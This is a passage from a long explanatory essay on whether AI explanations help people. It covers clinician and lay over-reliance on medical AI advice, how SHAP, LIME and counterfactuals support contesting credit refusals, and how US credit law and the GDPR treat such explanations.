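One harmless but irregular mole shows how the written explanations misled people. The model had called it a melanoma, and the language model's explanation cited the usual warning signs, such as one half of the mole not matching the other. The mole was somewhat asymmetrical, so a lay reader had little reason to doubt the diagnosis. Participants also trusted written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor.

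The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph. Without AI advice, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and advice raised that by 21.5 points. They gained most from the prediction alone (25.8 points) and least from the written explanation (17.7 points), although the difference was not significant. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the study's lead author, Orson Xu, suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion.

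That is plausible, but the physicians' results are weak evidence for it. The physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much further. Replacing a physician's own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis would not change their accuracy at all.

Xu and colleagues tried to account for the difficulty of the task by also giving it to 320 medical students, and found more "deferential" participants, defined as people who were never right when the model was wrong, among the students. However, each participant saw only two or three images with wrong advice. Someone with 11.5% accuracy on those images would get all of them wrong about three times in four without looking at the advice, so the label partly measures lack of skill.

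Written explanations did help the physicians in one way, by making their confidence match their accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was 0.49, compared with 0.08 when the physicians worked without the model. That could be useful, because a doctor who recognizes that she may be wrong can ask a colleague.

### What the reviews counted

Two 2026 reviews show how much the evidence depends on the outcome measured. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) collected 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images.

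| Outcome | Studies that measured it explicitly | Studies with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 |
| Practical usefulness | 22 | 20 |
| Decisions and diagnostic accuracy | 34 | 23 |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong advice | 6 | 2 |

The figure for diagnostic accuracy overstates the benefit of explanations, because some studies credit them with improvements that came from the predictions. In one experiment that the review counts as positive, the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with predictions and explanations. It had already reached 87.7% with predictions alone, and the explanations added no significant improvement.

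Of the six studies on safety, two found benefits, two found harm, one found no effect and one was mixed. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians went along with 86% of the errors deliberately introduced into the model's advice. Both studies that found benefits had redesigned the advice to prevent over-reliance, one by adding friction to the process and the other by presenting contrasting explanations. Most of the evidence on the other outcomes is weak too. Of the 51 studies, 33 involved ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias.

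*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) included only studies with at least 30 participants. Of the 13 that tested how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. Some results outside medicine were also null, including those for the fraud analysts who already had the model's score.

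The studies that looked separately at wrong advice had mixed results. In three, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept the wrong advice. In two others, explanations reduced clinicians' trust in the model, as they should when the advice is wrong. Only five of the 45 studies in this review measured attitudes, actions and performance together, so researchers often can't tell why performance changed.

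Laboratory results may also not carry over to hospitals. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings. Ud Din and colleagues describe a trial in an emergency department, where 45 physicians received predictions and heatmaps while they worked and did not change their diagnoses. Doctors who ignore a model avoid over-relying on it but also don't benefit from it.

### When checking is cheap

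The best evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance comes from maze-solving experiments. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the likely benefit. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will skip the check and accept the answer. An explanation should therefore help when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

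Five experiments with 731 participants in total tested this. Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its path through the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

- In small mazes of 10 by 10 squares, which people could easily solve themselves, the highlighted path made no difference to over-reliance.
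- In mazes of 25 by 25 squares, it had no clear effect.
- In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy.
- Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than a bare suggestion, because people had to trace them through the maze.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, the 15 people who saw this version never followed a wrong suggestion.

The last group was very small, but the pattern across the experiments is convincing. It also suggests why heatmaps and attributions do worse. An unbroken path proves that an exit is correct, and anyone can check it without knowing how the AI works. A SHAP value doesn't prove that a prediction is correct, so a doctor who learns that blood pressure added four points to a patient's predicted risk still has to assess the patient to check the prediction. The attribution helps only if it reveals a factor that plainly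 should not matter and she recognises it as such.

A recent success with radiologists may not show that doctors can use explanations in the same way. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4, a language model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning leading to a diagnosis.

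Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

Their figures on wrong advice don't support that conclusion. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step advice 30.4% of the time and the plain advice 30.6% of the time. Part of the improvement may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. The step-by-step format still performed better in a statistical model that adjusted for this difference. But when the researchers looked only at cases where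 GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. That comparison leaves out the cases where the format might have mattered most, so it doesn't settle whether the reasoning itself helped.

The list of diagnoses was worse at preventing errors. When its first entry was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Doctors use such lists to consider several possibilities, but the order of this one seems to have influenced their choice. All these explanations were arguments for a diagnosis, written in medical terms. LIME and SHAP attribute a model's output to its inputs, so even a clear success for the written format would be little evidence that they help people catch errors.

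Some positive results come from the study's design. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations made clinicians more accurate, but the researchers included only cases where the advice was correct, so more agreement could only improve the results. Other gains may be specific to explanations that resemble expert reasoning. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues report an improvement among dermatologists, who are trained to check such reasoning.

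Making people decide before they see the advice might also help, because the advice then can't shape their first impression. In the skin study, when the AI's advice came with written explanations, showing it first raised the share of physicians classed as deferential by 19 percentage points. The order made no difference to final accuracy, though, and Jackson and colleagues cite another study in which clinicians performed better when the advice came first. Deciding first at least leaves a record of what people thought without the model, which would show how often the advice changed a correct decision.

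### Do people check more carefully when more is at stake?

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) tested part of the idea that people over-rely on a model mainly in experiments, where mistakes have no consequences for them, and would be more careful with a patient's life. The 52 participants, recruited online, diagnosed an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures made of blocks. They judged 40 images alone and then again with an AI's advice, which was wrong for 12 of the images. They saw no explanations, so the experiment is about how stakes affect reliance in general.

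Twenty-four participants read that the disease was mild and could earn a £1.50 bonus by reaching 75% accuracy. The other 28 read that the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive, and they stood to lose some or all of a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%. Johnson eventually paid everyone the full £4.50. With the AI's advice, the second group took longer over each diagnosis but was no more accurate. It also over-relied on the advice more, a statistically significant difference with a small-to-medium effect.

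Johnson also looked at cases where the participant's first answer was right and the AI was wrong. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep their correct answer, and their odds of doing so roughly tripled with each standard deviation of extra time. In the raised-stakes group, extra time made almost no difference, since multiplying the study's two odds ratios (3.09 × 0.32) gives about 1, although Johnson describes longer deliberation as increasingly associated with reliance on wrong advice.

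The experiment is small, and the manipulation may have been weak, since both groups rated the diagnosis as very important. Its result also conflicts with one of the maze experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people either one cent or 50 cents for each maze they solved correctly, and the higher payment reduced over-reliance.

The difference between the two tasks could explain the conflict. Anyone who looks at a maze long enough will find the wall that the path crosses, but the block creatures were ambiguous, and looking harder could leave people less sure of their judgement. Johnson suggests that participants under pressure may have deferred to the AI because they could not verify their answers, or to share the responsibility. The payments also differed, as the maze solvers earned money for each correct answer while Johnson's participants had to reach an overall target.

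Many consequential decisions resemble the block creatures more than the maze. A doctor looking at an unclear scan, or a caseworker judging whether a child is at risk, often can't work out the right answer by thinking longer. Warning them that the decision is serious may only make them slower. They are more likely to catch a mistake if they can get evidence that doesn't come from the model, such as another test or a home visit.

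## Can an affected person use an explanation to challenge a decision?

The person affected by a decision often has evidence that the model's user lacks, for example that a debt on file belongs to someone else. An explanation might help them argue that the decision was wrong and should be reversed (contestation) or, if they accept it as correct, change their circumstances to get a different one (recourse).

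A refused applicant in a well-known set of German credit records shows the difference. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) trained a decision tree on the records, and it refused someone who had asked to borrow 1,344. They found that the smallest change to a single feature that would reverse the decision was to raise the amount requested to 1,382.

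The applicant could easily follow this advice by asking for 38 more. But recourse is meant to make her more likely to repay as well as to change the decision. Asking for a slightly larger loan would only exploit a quirk of the model, without improving her ability to repay.

She could instead use the same fact to contest the decision. A bank that won't lend her 1,344 has no obvious reason to lend her more, so something seems to be wrong with the model.

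The suspicion is reasonable here because the tree was right about 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right about 70%, and it refused 26% of the creditworthy applicants. Her case is also extreme, because the researchers chose the refused applicant who needed the smallest change to be approved. Even so, the explanation is little evidence of whether the tree should have approved her.

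### Attacking a strange rule

The usual argument is that explanations help people challenge decisions by exposing rules that make no sense. LIME gave the requested amount a weight of +0.0614 for this applicant, so asking for more appears to raise her chances. She can tell the bank that this is backwards and ask it to defend the rule or reconsider.

That argument depends on her intuition about how lending should work. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call intuition the "unacknowledged bridge" between describing a model and judging it. They find this reliance on intuition unsatisfying, because people often value machine learning for finding patterns that defy intuition. A bank could reply that its rule seems odd but is accurate. For example, very high incomes might go with irregular self-employment and so with more missed payments. Selbst and Barocas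 want people to ask how and why the developers built the model, as well as what it does.

The bank could also reply that the error is in the explanation, not the model. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) points out that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model. That reply wouldn't work against the counterfactual, because anyone with access to the tree can enter 1,382 and see that it approves the loan.

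Freiesleben and colleagues therefore ask what the applicant could prove in the best case, where her intuition is correct and the explanation is accurate.

### What makes a decision wrong

Their answer depends on separating two standards of correctness.

- A decision is **normatively correct** if it matches the fact that the bank cares about, which is whether she would repay. "Normative" refers to the bank's own aims, which may or may not be morally good.
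- A decision is **epistemically correct** if it is the right one given the features that the bank considers. The bank should approve her if p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the true probability that someone with her features x repays, and τ is the lowest probability the bank accepts.

The bank approves her if the model's estimate of the probability that she will repay, based on the features in the bank's records, is above τ. It doesn't know the true probability or whether she will repay. An error in the estimate or in the records can therefore lead to a wrong decision.

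Suppose a bank requires at least an 80% probability of repayment, and 85% of people with an applicant's features repay. Approving her is epistemically correct. If the model estimates her probability at 75%, the bank refuses her and makes an epistemic error. But if she would have lost her job and defaulted, the refusal is still normatively correct.

From these standards, Freiesleben and colleagues derive four levels of contestability, listed here from the strongest grounds for reversal to the weakest.

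| Level | What the applicant can show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about whether she would repay | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is wrong given her features | Incorrect feature values, predictive multiplicity |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about some similar case | Counterfactuals or anchors, with a correct intuition |
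| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some similar case | LIME, with a correct intuition |

### Why the explanations show only a nearby error

A counterfactual conflicts with the intuition that nearly identical people should get the same decision. If that intuition holds for loans of 1,344 and 1,382, the tree must be wrong either to refuse the smaller loan or to approve the larger one. To overturn her refusal, the applicant would have to show that the larger loan deserved approval, and the counterfactual can't show that.

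Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has one feature, ranging from 0 to 1. The true probability of repayment equals the feature. The model's estimate is twice the feature until the feature reaches 0.5, then falls in a straight line to 0, and the bank approves anyone whose estimate is above 0.5. It correctly refuses a person at 0.2, whose estimate is 0.4, but wrongly approves a person at 0.26, whose estimate is 0.52. The counterfactual at 0.26 exposes a real error, but correcting it would not help the person at 0.2.

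A LIME explanation can prove even less. For someone at 0.6 in the same example, the model's estimate falls as the feature rises, although the true probability rises. LIME would report this backwards slope with perfect fidelity. Yet the model correctly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7, even though its estimates there are wrong.

Even this weak conclusion holds only if LIME's samples stay close to the case and its linear fit is good enough that the backwards slope isn't caused by a poor fit. LIME samples widely by default, so a conflict with intuition may reflect an error on cases far from the applicant's.

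Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate anchors with a different refused applicant and a simpler tree. The tree refused all 83 people in the training data who had a certain type of current account and a loan of more than 31 months. The researchers compare this with a possible reason for approval, which is that people with long loans and certain levels of savings deserve credit. Ten people in the training data met both sets of conditions. If the reason is sound, the tree was wrong to refuse those ten, but that doesn't help an applicant who lacks the savings. An applicant with the savings could win by proving that the reason is sound, without using the anchor.

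Most models make errors somewhere, so a nearby error is weak evidence that this applicant's refusal was one of them.

### Evidence about the applicant's own case

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can, by the bank's own standards, justify reversing a decision. Below are hypothetical examples of each for the applicant who asked for 1,344.

#### Predictive multiplicity

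Equally well-supported models can disagree about an applicant because training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random number that starts the process. Suppose the bank repeats its whole procedure and obtains 100 models that are about equally accurate, of which 60 refuse the applicant and 40 approve her. If approval is correct, 60 models are wrong about her. If refusal is correct, 40 are. So at least 40% are wrong either way:

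probability of an epistemic error ≥ the smaller of (share approving, share refusing)

This assumes that her recorded features are accurate and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it used. The bound can't exceed 50%, so by itself it can't show that an error is more likely than not. It also applies to a model picked at random, not to the refusal she received. The bound is 1% whether 99 of the 100 models refuse her or only the bank's does, although she would have a much better complaint in the second case.

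*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) makes the same distinction, describing multiplicity as whether a prediction could have been different, regardless of whether it was correct. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) concludes that an applicant may have grounds to question a loan refusal if an equally accurate model would approve the loan.

Many people would find no such disagreement among the models. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), all the models agreed in nearly 70% of cases, and the disagreements were concentrated among people near the threshold. The models also made largely the same mistakes, so a refusal can be wrong even when every model supports it.

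An applicant can't train 100 models herself. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends that providers of high-risk systems look for equally accurate models and make any conflicting predictions from these models available to the organisations that use the systems. Freiesleben and colleagues want the affected person to receive this information too.

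#### Incorrect feature values

If the applicant had asked for 1,382 but a clerk had typed 1,344, correcting the record would reverse the decision, because the tree approves 1,382. More typical errors include an outdated employment status, a duplicate entry in a credit history, and a court judgment against someone with the same name.

The proof assumes that the model is correct, which is a strong assumption for this tree. But a bank that rejects the assumption admits that it doesn't trust the model it used to refuse her. She can therefore use the argument to hold the bank to its own rule, even an odd one such as a preference for a loan of 1,382.

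An explanation is an inefficient way to find such errors. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine Aisha, whose mortgage application fails because the bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her what ratio would have earned approval, she may notice that hers is already low enough. If the bank instead tells her about a different change that would have earned approval, she learns nothing about the error. Showing her the record would be simpler and would let her check every entry. Freiesleben and colleagues also propose letting applicants run the model on a limited number of corrected inputs to see whether an error affected the decision.

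#### Overruling evidence

The applicant may have evidence that the model doesn't use, such as receipts for ten years of rent paid on time. The bank's refusal could be correct given the recorded features but wrong once the receipts are included. Similarly, a student flagged by cheating-detection software could produce early drafts of the essay.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that an ideal model with more features makes, on average, no more normative errors than one with fewer. As stated, the theorem is too general, because it holds for a threshold of 50% but not for every threshold. Suppose a bank requires an 80% chance of repayment and knows only that 90% of its applicants repay. It approves everyone and is wrong about 10% of them. New evidence then shows that 40% of the applicants each have a 75% chance of repaying and that the rest are certain to repay. The bank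 now refuses the first group and is wrong about three quarters of it, or 30% of all applicants.

The extra evidence still benefits the bank. An 80% threshold makes sense if a default costs the bank 4 units and turning away a good customer costs it 1. With those costs, the bank's total falls from 40 to 30 units per 100 applicants. But applicants can't assume that more evidence will mean fewer wrong refusals.

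She also has to persuade the bank that the receipts matter, because none of its models take them into account. Her argument is strongest when the model is inaccurate or her case is close to the threshold.

### When the bank chooses the explanation

Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and that it will correct a mistake once someone proves it. They don't address what happens when the bank and the applicant want different things. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that the two sides' interests normally conflict when someone wants to contest a decision. The bank knows that the applicant may use its explanation against it, so it has an incentive to choose one that is hard to attack, whereas an engineer explaining a model to a colleague wants to reveal its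 faults.

It has plenty of choice, because different methods often disagree. It can also change a method's settings, the background data or even the model. Bordt and colleagues give several examples:

- With a common type of black-box model and the German credit data, each person had more than 100 different counterfactuals.
- Fewer than half of the counterfactuals for one credit model also worked for another, for a typical person to whom both models gave the same decision.
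- On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions matched.

The bank would be unlikely to tell our applicant that she should have asked for 38 more. It could probably find a more sensible-sounding counterfactual that is equally true of the model, such as a shorter loan or larger savings.

Bordt and colleagues show that companies can do this, but not how often they do. Their argument holds even without fraud, because each choice may be defensible and an outsider has no uniquely correct explanation to compare it with. An outside examiner would need to query the model to check that an explanation fits it. They argue that an examiner who can do that should ignore the explanation and test the model directly.

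In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of a credit decision, including SHAP values, and collected nine questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They judged whether an explanation met European data-protection law largely by whether it would help people exercise their rights. The sample is small, but legal experts might have to use such explanations in a dispute.

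### A right to question the model

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes giving people "evidentiary rights" so that they can investigate a decision without first filing a lawsuit. They could verify the data, compare their treatment with that of similar people and test the model. For the testing, Stewart proposes "counterfactual interrogation", in which the affected person chooses what to change:

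1. The person asks for access within 30 days of the decision.
2. The organisation provides a test version of the same model that made the decision.
3. The person submits up to 50 altered versions of their case and sees the scores.
4. If a change that shouldn't matter makes a large enough difference, the person can appeal, and the organisation has to justify the difference.

In Stewart's example, hiring software gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. This result gives her grounds to appeal but doesn't automatically reverse the decision.

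Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, 120 of which had ended. People with at least some access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109 cases, and those without it won 1 of 11. People with access won 92% to 94% of their cases whether the organisation had given a good explanation, a partial one or none.

These figures are weak evidence that access helps claimants win. Strong cases are more likely to reach court and to obtain evidence, as Stewart acknowledges, and very few cases had no access. One person did all the coding and, in borderline cases, recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, so the measure of access partly reflects the strength of the case.

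A company could make its model behave well during tests and differently in real use, much as some carmakers cheated on emissions tests, so Stewart also proposes unannounced audits by regulators. Many people would need help choosing what to test.

### Starting a review and winning it

Huang and Grote defend counterfactuals as a basis for some challenges. They distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision, and define contestability by the lower standard. By that standard, the difference between 1,344 and 1,382 could help the applicant get a review even though it doesn't prove that she deserved a loan. This is compatible with the proofs by Freiesleben and colleagues, which concern what would justify overturning a decision.

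Their clearest example is discrimination. If a rejected job applicant learns that the model would have offered him an interview had he been white, that may be enough for him to demand a review. The explanation need not show that he was the best candidate, because his complaint is that the model used a forbidden reason. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set such ethical grounds aside.

Other discrimination cases need more than a counterfactual. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, challenged his rejections for low-skilled jobs that required applicants to take personality tests. A counterfactual could show that a better test score would have got him an interview, but he would still have had to show that his illness had lowered his score and had little bearing on his ability to do the work.

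Checking for discrimination can also take many queries. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept a white man with the same record. Each additional yes-or-no characteristic roughly doubles the number of combinations to check.

Huang and Grote agree with Bordt and colleagues that a company can't be trusted to choose the useful counterfactual. They propose that affected people ask their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the model. They would limit the number of questions, because unlimited access could let someone copy the model or infer private information. Their proposal helps applicants by giving them control over the questions, as do Stewart's similar proposal and Bordt and colleagues' advice to query the model directly.

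These positions therefore conflict less than their titles suggest, but opposed interests remain a problem for Freiesleben and colleagues' proposal. They want the bank to draw its alternative models at random from its own training procedure. A bank that wanted to hide disagreement could design a narrow procedure whose models nearly always agree, so someone independent would have to check how the bank produced them. Challenges based on incorrect records or overruling evidence are less vulnerable, because the applicant can bring her own documents.

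It is also unclear how much evidence should trigger a review. If any odd result for a similar application were enough, many refused applicants could demand one. Stewart wants regulators to define which changes shouldn't matter, and expects demand to be manageable, since there are about eight million credit-report disputes a year among 200 million American consumers. A regulator might well decide that adding 38 to a loan of 1,344 shouldn't turn a refusal into an approval. The applicant would then get her review, but the reviewer would still need her corrected record, the other models' decisions or her rent receipts to decide whether she should get the loan.

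## Do credit, data-protection and AI laws accept such explanations?

Stewart's proposed right to question a model goes well beyond what most refused borrowers have now. They have a right to some kind of explanation, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in the United States and under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act in the European Union. None of these laws mentions SHAP or LIME, and no court is known to have decided whether either tool satisfies them.

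| Law | Does it require an explanation? | Must the explanation be faithful to the model? | Could an approximate attribution satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Yes, the principal reasons for refusing credit | The reasons must be factors the lender really used, but it need not say how they counted | Probably, if the lender can show that it picks the right factors |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Yes, for significant decisions that are solely automated | It must describe the procedure actually applied | Open to argument, and a counterfactual is safer |
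| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for significant decisions based on most of the high-risk systems the Act lists | The text does not say | Not alone, because the person must also learn what role the system played |

### Specific reasons for a refusal

An American lender that refuses credit to a consumer has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. It must give its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The duty also applies when a lender closes an account or refuses to raise a credit limit. It comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets the detailed rules in Regulation B. Those rules don't allow a lender to say only that the applicant's score was too low.

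The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must not list a factor that its scoring system does not use or leave out one that was a principal reason. But it does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

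The legal standard therefore requires less than full fidelity to the model. A SHAP value of +0.3 can mislead someone about what would happen if the feature rose, but a notice that only names the feature doesn't include that information. The attribution only has to identify the right features to list. This is convenient for lenders, but applicants may have to guess whether raising or lowering a feature would help them.

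The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. Listing those factors doesn't satisfy ECOA, because the reasons for a low credit score may differ from the lender's reasons for refusing the loan.

### From SHAP values to reason codes

Lenders usually express their reasons as reason codes, standard phrases such as "too many recent applications for credit". A lender could get from SHAP values to reason codes like this:

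1. Find out what refused the applicant. If an automatic rule did, such as one excluding anyone with a bankruptcy, the lender must name that factor and has no use for SHAP. If the application passed the model and a loan officer then refused it, the reasons must come from the officer's review.
2. Choose the background data, for example all applicants, or only those who narrowly passed.
3. Calculate the SHAP values against that background.
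4. Keep the features that pushed the score towards refusal.
5. Group features that describe the same thing, add up their values and match each group to a phrase. Three measures of card debt that cost 6 points each cost 18 together, and so outrank a single feature that costs 10.
6. Send the largest few. The CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

The choice in the second step can change the reasons, and the CFPB's interpretation expressly allows two options. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those at or slightly above the pass mark. If the score is a simple sum of points, the applicant's shortfall on each factor equals the factor's SHAP value with the sign reversed, using the chosen comparison group as the background.

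Suppose the pass mark is 200 and an applicant scores 150:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, narrow passes | Shortfall against all | Shortfall against narrow passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 45 | 80 | 60 | 35 | 15 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 58 | 37 | 28 | 7 |
| Card balances | 35 | 60 | 58 | 25 | 23 |
| Debt relative to income | 40 | 52 | 50 | 12 | 10 |
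| Total | 150 | 250 | 205 | 100 | 55 |

If the lender sends two reasons and compares her with all applicants, her notice will list missed payments and a short credit history. If it compares her with people who narrowly passed, the notice will list card balances and missed payments, and the length of her history will rank last. Her score and the scorecard are the same either way, and both notices follow a method that the CFPB accepts. The second comparison seems more useful to her because it shows what separated her from people who just qualified for a loan. But a lender that wanted to steer attention away from a factor could still choose the first.

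### Is SHAP accurate enough for Regulation B?

The regulation can be read as accepting or rejecting SHAP. In favour of SHAP, the CFPB's interpretation requires no single method and accepts any that gives results "substantially similar" to those of the two methods it describes, which compare the applicant with an average. SHAP makes the same kind of comparison and extends it to models whose features interact.

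One argument against SHAP is that a model with interactions has no separate score for each factor, so there are no factor scores against which to judge whether SHAP's results are similar. That leaves only the basic requirement that the lender's reasons be accurate. An attribution that credits the wrong factor does not meet that requirement, even if the method is well regarded.

Compliance depends more on a method's details than on its name. Conditional SHAP can assign importance to a feature that the model never uses, as an example from Janzing and colleagues shows. A lender that listed such a feature would break the rule against naming factors it didn't score. Interventional TreeSHAP avoids that error and gives the same answer every time. LIME is harder to defend if a second run could produce different reasons for the letter.

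### Two circulars and their withdrawal

The CFPB once took a position between these readings. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB called post-hoc explanations approximations whose accuracy lenders must be able to validate, and warned that this may be impossible for less interpretable models.

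In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB said that lenders could not simply tick the nearest of the common reasons listed on Regulation B's sample forms if it did not accurately describe the real reason. If an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop.

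The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives three reasons: the Bureau now wants guidance only where it is necessary and reduces compliance burdens, it is cutting back its enforcement, and it sees no reliance on the old guidance that would justify keeping it. The Bureau calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but says it should not rely on the documents while it reviews them. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, counts 67 withdrawn documents. Its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) points out that the notice does not dispute the content of any of them.

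The withdrawal had a limited effect on the law because much of what the circulars said quoted existing rules. Regulation B still bars a lender from ticking the closest reason on the form when that was not the factor it used. The footnote on validating post-hoc explanations cited no rule, so it was the Bureau's own view, and lenders no longer have to treat it as official policy. The same is true of the examples about professions and shops. But if someone sued, a lender that has never tested its attributions would still struggle to prove that its reasons are accurate.

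The CFPB has since amended Regulation B. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the final rule of April 22, 2026 weakens fair-lending enforcement and the protections against discouraging applicants, and nearly eliminates special credit programmes run for profit. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to NASCUS's *CFPB Rule Summaries*. It does not change the duty to give reasons, which is also in the statute. State attorneys general and other federal regulators can enforce that duty too, but a refused applicant has less chance of seeing it enforced when the main federal enforcer is less active.

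Some states are adding their own duties. Colorado's amended AI law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct errors. Seeing and correcting that data would help someone refused because of another person's debt more than a better attribution would.

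### Testing attributions on credit models

FinRegLab, a research organisation that studies financial technology, tested whether explanation tools are good enough for these notices. It built a range of underwriting models and applied tools from seven companies, along with open-source ones including SHAP. FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023) evaluates the tools for fidelity and consistency, including whether they gave the same answers to the same questions about the same models.

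Consistency is the weaker test of the two, because tools that share a background dataset can agree on the wrong factor, and two correct calculations can disagree, as the scorecard above shows. The earlier experiments on credit data, in which SHAP often did little better than guessing, are also inconclusive here. They mostly tested how the output responds to a change in a feature, whereas Regulation B is about which factors counted.

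A lender could test whether its notices give the principal reasons for refusal. For a sample of refused applicants, it would set each factor named in the notice, one at a time, to a value typical of people who narrowly passed, and rerun the model. It would then do the same with the factors the notice left out. If changing the omitted factors regularly raises the score more than changing the named ones, the notices are probably missing principal reasons. Changing one factor at a time will miss some interactions, so the lender should also change them in pairs.

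Some banks already validate explanation techniques in the specific context where they use them. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) includes this validation. The framework came out of discussions with banks in a working group convened under a federal regulator's programme. It describes practice, and the government has not endorsed it.

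### The GDPR and the ten-euro phone contract

European data-protection law covers automated decisions in any industry. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific legislation. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives people access to their data and, at least for such automated decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

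The word "solely" could have exempted most lenders, since a bank can say that a member of staff made the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

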